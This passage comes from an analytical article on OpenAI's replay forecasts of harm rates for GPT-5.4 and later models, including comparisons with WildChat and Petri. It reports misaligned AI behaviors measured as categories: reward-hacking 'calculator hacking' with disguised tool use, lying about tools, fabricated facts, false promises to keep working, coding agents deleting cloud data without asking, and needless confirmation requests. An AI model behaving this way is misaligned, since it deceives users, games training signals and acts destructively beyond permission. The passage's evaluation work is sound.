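Only the March forecasts could have informed the decision to release GPT-5.4, and they did not clearly beat either baseline. The April forecasts beat Challenging Prompts, but partly because of the programming error. The final p-value for the comparison with Challenging Prompts is below the usual 0.05 threshold, but Williams and colleagues don't call the result confirmatory because they corrected the baseline after seeing the outcomes.

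In its public announcement, OpenAI calls the GPT-5.4 predictions pre-registered but doesn't mention the April revision or the failure to beat the previous rate, both of which the paper discloses.

### The scoring rule

The p-values come from a score called the binomial negative log-likelihood, which measures how surprising the real outcome is under each forecast. If the forecast rate is $p$ and the grader labels a share $\hat\theta$ of the real responses as harmful, the score per response is

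$$\ell(p) = -\big[\hat\theta \log p + (1-\hat\theta)\log(1-p)\big].$$

Lower is better, and the best possible forecast is $p = \hat\theta$. For rare harms, a forecast that is $\rho$ times the realized rate scores worse than a perfect one by about

$$\hat\theta\,(\rho - 1 - \log \rho).$$

For a given ratio of forecast to true rate, the absolute error is therefore proportional to how common the harm is. Forecasting half the true rate misses 30 times as many occurrences of a harm that occurs 300 times per 100,000 turns as of one that occurs 10 times.

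Williams and colleagues mostly report their results as the factor by which the forecast was too high or too low, which gives rare harms as much weight as common ones. They prefer this measure for practical purposes, but used the likelihood score for the formal tests because it reflects how the counts arise.

To get a p-value, they averaged the differences between the two methods' scores across categories. If neither method is better, each difference could as easily have had the opposite sign, so the test counts how many of the possible sign combinations favor replay at least as strongly as the real data. Nine categories have 512 combinations, and 24 of them met that condition in the final comparison with Challenging Prompts, giving a p-value of 24/512, or 0.047. The test assumes the categories are independent, although a fault in the replay environment could affect several at once.

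### Why the previous rate was hard to beat

Replay had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but the previous rate had a slightly better average. These six categories had the largest effect on that average (rates are per 100,000 turns, and the score differences are multiplied by 100,000):

| Category | Realized rate | Replay forecast | Previous rate | Score difference (positive favors previous rate) |
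|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 | +99.6 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 | −97.4 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 | +57.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 246.8 | 339.0 | 244.0 | +13.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 17.6 | 22.6 | 45.0 | −10.3 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 56.0 | +7.6 |
| All 20 categories | | | | +64.6 |

The result depends on a few common behaviors. When the figure for fabricated facts was mistyped as 74, replay did better on average than the previous rate. With only that number corrected, the previous rate did better.

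The previous model's rate comes from real users and working tools, so it differs from the new model's rate only because of chance and real changes between the two models. Replay can detect those changes, but its rebuilt environment introduces other errors.

Suppose that after a release, 16 of 20 harm rates change by a factor of 1.2 and the other four triple, while replay's estimates are all off by a factor of 1.5. For the 16 small changes, the pre-release rate is the closer estimate, and replay may get the direction of the change wrong. But for the four rates that triple, replay shows at least a doubling, and these are the changes a developer most needs to know about.

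Something similar seems to have happened with GPT-5.4. Replay came closer than the previous rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Grouping categories by how much their rates changed exaggerates this contrast, because the size of the change is also the previous rate's error. The grouping therefore favors replay in the first group and the previous rate in the second.

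Replay's overall accuracy is also less impressive compared with this baseline. Across all 60 pairs of category and release, forecast and realized rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some categories are over 100 times as common as others, so any forecast that ranks them roughly correctly will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for the previous rate. Both methods had a median error of about 1.5× for that release, the same as replay's median over all three releases.

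### Predicting which harms would increase

Before a release, a developer may care more about whether a harm will become more common than about its exact rate. Williams and colleagues tested whether replay and Challenging Prompts predicted the direction of change, using the nine categories that have Challenging Prompts scores across all three releases. In 13 of the 27 cases, the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these, and Challenging Prompts in seven. Across all tracked categories, replay was right for 84% of changes that large.

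Replay was right and Challenging Prompts wrong in five of the 13 cases, and the reverse never happened. Both missed a rise in sexual content with GPT-5.2. The five-to-none split is suggestive, but its p-value is 0.06. Three of the five cases also come from one category, extremism, where every model had a perfect score on Challenging Prompts. The test therefore predicted no change, which Williams and colleagues count as wrong. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, replay was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times, about what chance would give.

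A developer can't know in advance which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, so it is more useful to measure how often predicted changes come true. Going by the rounded rates in the appendix, replay predicted a change of at least 1.5× in roughly 12 of the 27 cases. The real rate moved in the predicted direction in about ten of those, and by at least 1.5× in about seven. The clearest false signal concerned help with violent wrongdoing, where replay predicted that GPT-5.2 would more than halve the rate, but the rate rose by about a quarter.

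Replay also predicted rates more accurately than Challenging Prompts in six of the nine categories for GPT-5.4. Much of its advantage came from non-violent wrongdoing and sexual content. For non-violent wrongdoing, the realized rate was 11.4 violations per 100,000 turns. Replay predicted 12.0, while the fitted line predicted only 0.7 because GPT-5.4 had no failures in the test. For sexual content, the realized rate was 110.2, compared with predictions of 92.1 from replay and 53.9 from the fitted line.

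Replay's lead over the Challenging Prompts estimates reflects the weakness of that baseline more than the strength of replay. Based on the sum of the published score differences for these nine categories, repeating GPT-5.2's rates would have beaten the baseline by almost as much as replay did.

### Calculator hacking

The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses the browser tool as a calculator and disguises that use. OpenAI regards this as reward hacking, in which a model earns credit in training without doing what its developers intended. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1.

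Williams and colleagues report that their automated audit of GPT-5.1's simulated responses would have found calculator hacking before release, even though nobody had a category for it. The old conversations didn't need to contain the behavior, because GPT-5.1 produced it when it answered the old requests. This result is retrospective and covers only one behavior. For GPT-5.4, they predicted no new type of misalignment above their detection threshold of about 2.9 per 100,000, and the audit of real traffic found no new type.

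The replay forecast for GPT-5.4's rate of calculator hacking was badly wrong. GPT-5.2 had produced 11.0 cases per 100,000 turns. Replay predicted a fall to 1.7, but the rate more than tripled to 35.2. A developer who trusted the forecast would have wrongly concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

Chance can't explain the gap between the forecast and the rate seen after release. A forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 from about 200,000 prefixes corresponds to roughly three cases, which is compatible with a true rate of at most 4.4 per 100,000. The earlier comparison of replays showed that most of the error came from the replay environment. An ordinary confidence interval does not include this kind of error, so it would have made the forecast look far more certain than it was.

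Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the method in its current form. OpenAI makes a related point about false alarms in its announcement. If a replay is sometimes badly wrong, a developer who sees a large predicted increase can't tell whether the new model or the replay is at fault.

### When the same grader labels both sides

The same GPT-5 Thinking graders labeled the replayed responses and the real ones. This is necessary for a fair comparison, but it means a match between the two rates doesn't show that the labels are right. If a grader mistakes medical questions about sex for sexual content, it will do so before and after release, and both rates will be too high.

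A poor grader can even make a forecast look more accurate than it is. The invented grader from earlier raised false alarms that turned true rates of 10 and 20 per 100,000 into observed rates of 59 and 68. If the candidate's true harm rate is 10 in replay and 20 in real use, the forecast is 50% too low, but with this grader it appears only 13% too low.

The concern applies to fabricated facts, the category that most influences the comparison with the previous rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) notes that the judge for this category has lower precision, meaning that more of its flags are false alarms. Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had already validated for its system cards, but the forecast of 127.2 and the realized rate of 322.3 for this category may both be far from the rate at which GPT-5.4 actually made up facts.

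To check the grader's labels, the company would need people to read a sample of flagged and unflagged responses from both the replay and real traffic. This would also show whether the grader's error rate differs between the two.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside auditors don't have OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues also tried a public dataset, WildChat. It contains conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats. The team took 100,000 of these conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final response to every one.

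Forecasts from WildChat were off from the rates in OpenAI's real traffic by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT logs. For a given harm, the WildChat replay correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate 63.9% of the time. This is significantly better than guessing, but still wrong in more than a third of comparisons.

Sheahan and Carroll describe a larger version of the experiment, and some of their figures differ from those in the paper:

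| | Williams and colleagues | Sheahan and Carroll |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same three, plus o3 and GPT-5 |
| Categories | 20 | 19 |
| Mean error for misaligned behavior, when the grader sees the model's reasoning | 2.5× | 3.6× |
| The same, when it doesn't | 3.1× | 4.0× |

Sheahan and Carroll attribute such differences to the two extra models. Their list of categories also differs slightly. It includes biological risk but leaves out sexual content involving minors and the category for responses in which the model reasons that it is being tested.

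In this larger experiment, 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. They are accurate enough to distinguish a behavior that occurs once in 1,000 responses from one that occurs once in 100,000, but not precise enough to show whether the rate of a harm has doubled. The forecasts still preserved some differences between models. WildChat prefixes led GPT-5.1 to hack the calculator about as often as it did in real use, although the conversations were well over a year older than the model.

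Forecasts were much worse for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, including lying about tools, fabricated facts and false promises to keep working in the background. The raw error factors for these six averaged about 37 times those in the other categories. The 3.6× in the table must be a different kind of average, because these six make up most of the eight misalignment categories. A few very large errors probably dominate the raw average. But forecasts for the six categories were also significantly worse on a version of the likelihood score, so the weakness doesn't depend on the choice of average.

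WildChat's content probably explains much of this. Most of the sampled conversations were very short, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. A model can't misreport a tool's result in a conversation that gives it no reason to use a tool.

Outside auditors may also get less accurate estimates than these. Sheahan and Carroll ran the WildChat prefixes through the same sampling and safety systems that OpenAI uses in production. An auditor who sends the prefixes through a developer's API may get different system prompts, tools and filters, which would make the environment error larger.

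### Ranking models from four companies

Public conversations let researchers test models from different companies on the same requests. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies. Companies have different rules about what a model may say, so Sheahan and Carroll dropped OpenAI's categories and had GPT-5.4 Thinking flag any behavior it judged misaligned.

They compared the resulting ranking of models with published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented conversations designed to provoke serious misbehavior. Eleven models appeared in both sets. The two methods put 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models in the same order, and the rank correlation was 0.973.

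The agreement is surprising, because WildChat consists mostly of short, ordinary chats and Petri tests for behavior such as deception and attempts to escape oversight. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary misbehavior may indicate how a model acts when the stakes are high, or that Petri's overall score may largely reflect ordinary faults such as made-up facts and poorly judged refusals, but they don't know which is right. If the second explanation is right, the agreement provides little evidence about high-stakes behavior. The rankings may also agree partly because newer models do better on both tests, which could happen even if the tests measure different things.

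The judge could also favor models from its own company. When Sheahan and Carroll repeated the ranking with OpenAI's o3 as the judge, only five of 105 pairs changed order. The result therefore doesn't depend on one particular model, but both judges come from OpenAI and may apply its standards for good behavior. A judge from another company would be a stronger check.

The ranking also cannot be compared with realized rates. Sheahan and Carroll could validate WildChat for OpenAI's models because they had access to OpenAI's traffic, but they had no such data for the other companies. Williams and colleagues add that WildChat may suit OpenAI's models especially well because it consists of old ChatGPT conversations. They encourage other AI companies to test public conversations against their own traffic. An independent group can repeat the replay, but it needs a company's private data to check the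 forecasts.

### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI continued to publish replay forecasts after GPT-5.4. In the GPT-5.5 system card, dated April 23, 2026, OpenAI calls the method "still experimental" and warns that its estimates are sometimes significantly biased. OpenAI based this warning on a same-model replay, in which GPT-5.4's replayed rates differed from its real ones.

In the next card, for GPT-5.6 in July, OpenAI says it couldn't fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with the rates seen after release because its replay pipeline had changed too much in the meantime.

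The forecast rate of harassment fell from about 56 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.5 in April to 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. But when OpenAI replayed both models with the new pipeline, it found no significant difference in harassment, so GPT-5.5's new replay rate must have been well below 56. Most of the apparent improvement must therefore have come from changes in how OpenAI produced or graded the responses.

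A company can avoid this problem by keeping the old pipeline and graders until it has checked the forecasts made with them. Otherwise, it can rerun the old forecast with the new pipeline. For example, OpenAI could replay GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.4's conversations again and use the new graders on both the replay and GPT-5.5's real traffic. This test would be retrospective, but it would show whether the changes had made the forecasts more accurate.

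The GPT-5.6 card reports same-model replays of GPT-5.5. The median error was 1.2× for disallowed content, and OpenAI considers most of those errors consistent with chance. For misaligned behavior, the median was 1.5×, and several errors were too large for chance to explain. These figures measure only the environment error, so a forecast for a new model could be further off if people change what they ask.

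For Sol, OpenAI predicted about the same overall rate of disallowed content as for GPT-5.5. It predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, to about 70 per 100,000 turns, and that harmful responses on mental health would fall by roughly 40%, to about 20 per 100,000. It also predicted that Sol would misrepresent finished work about 30% less often. OpenAI called a change significant if its p-value was below 0.1 and did not correct for testing many categories, so some of the predicted changes may be due to chance.

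OpenAI has reported checking one later forecast, for coding agents used inside the company. Replay predicted that Sol would take more severity-3 actions than GPT-5.5, meaning actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. When OpenAI monitored real internal use of Sol, it saw increases similar in size to those predicted. This supports using replay to compare agents, but some of the prefixes came from sessions with a nearly finished version of Sol, so the replay was closer to Sol's eventual use than one based only on GPT-5.5's sessions would have been.

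By September, OpenAI listed such a comparison among the main safety findings for a new release. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cites the simulated comparison of Astra with Sol on internal coding tasks, mentioned earlier, as part of its evidence that Astra is better aligned.
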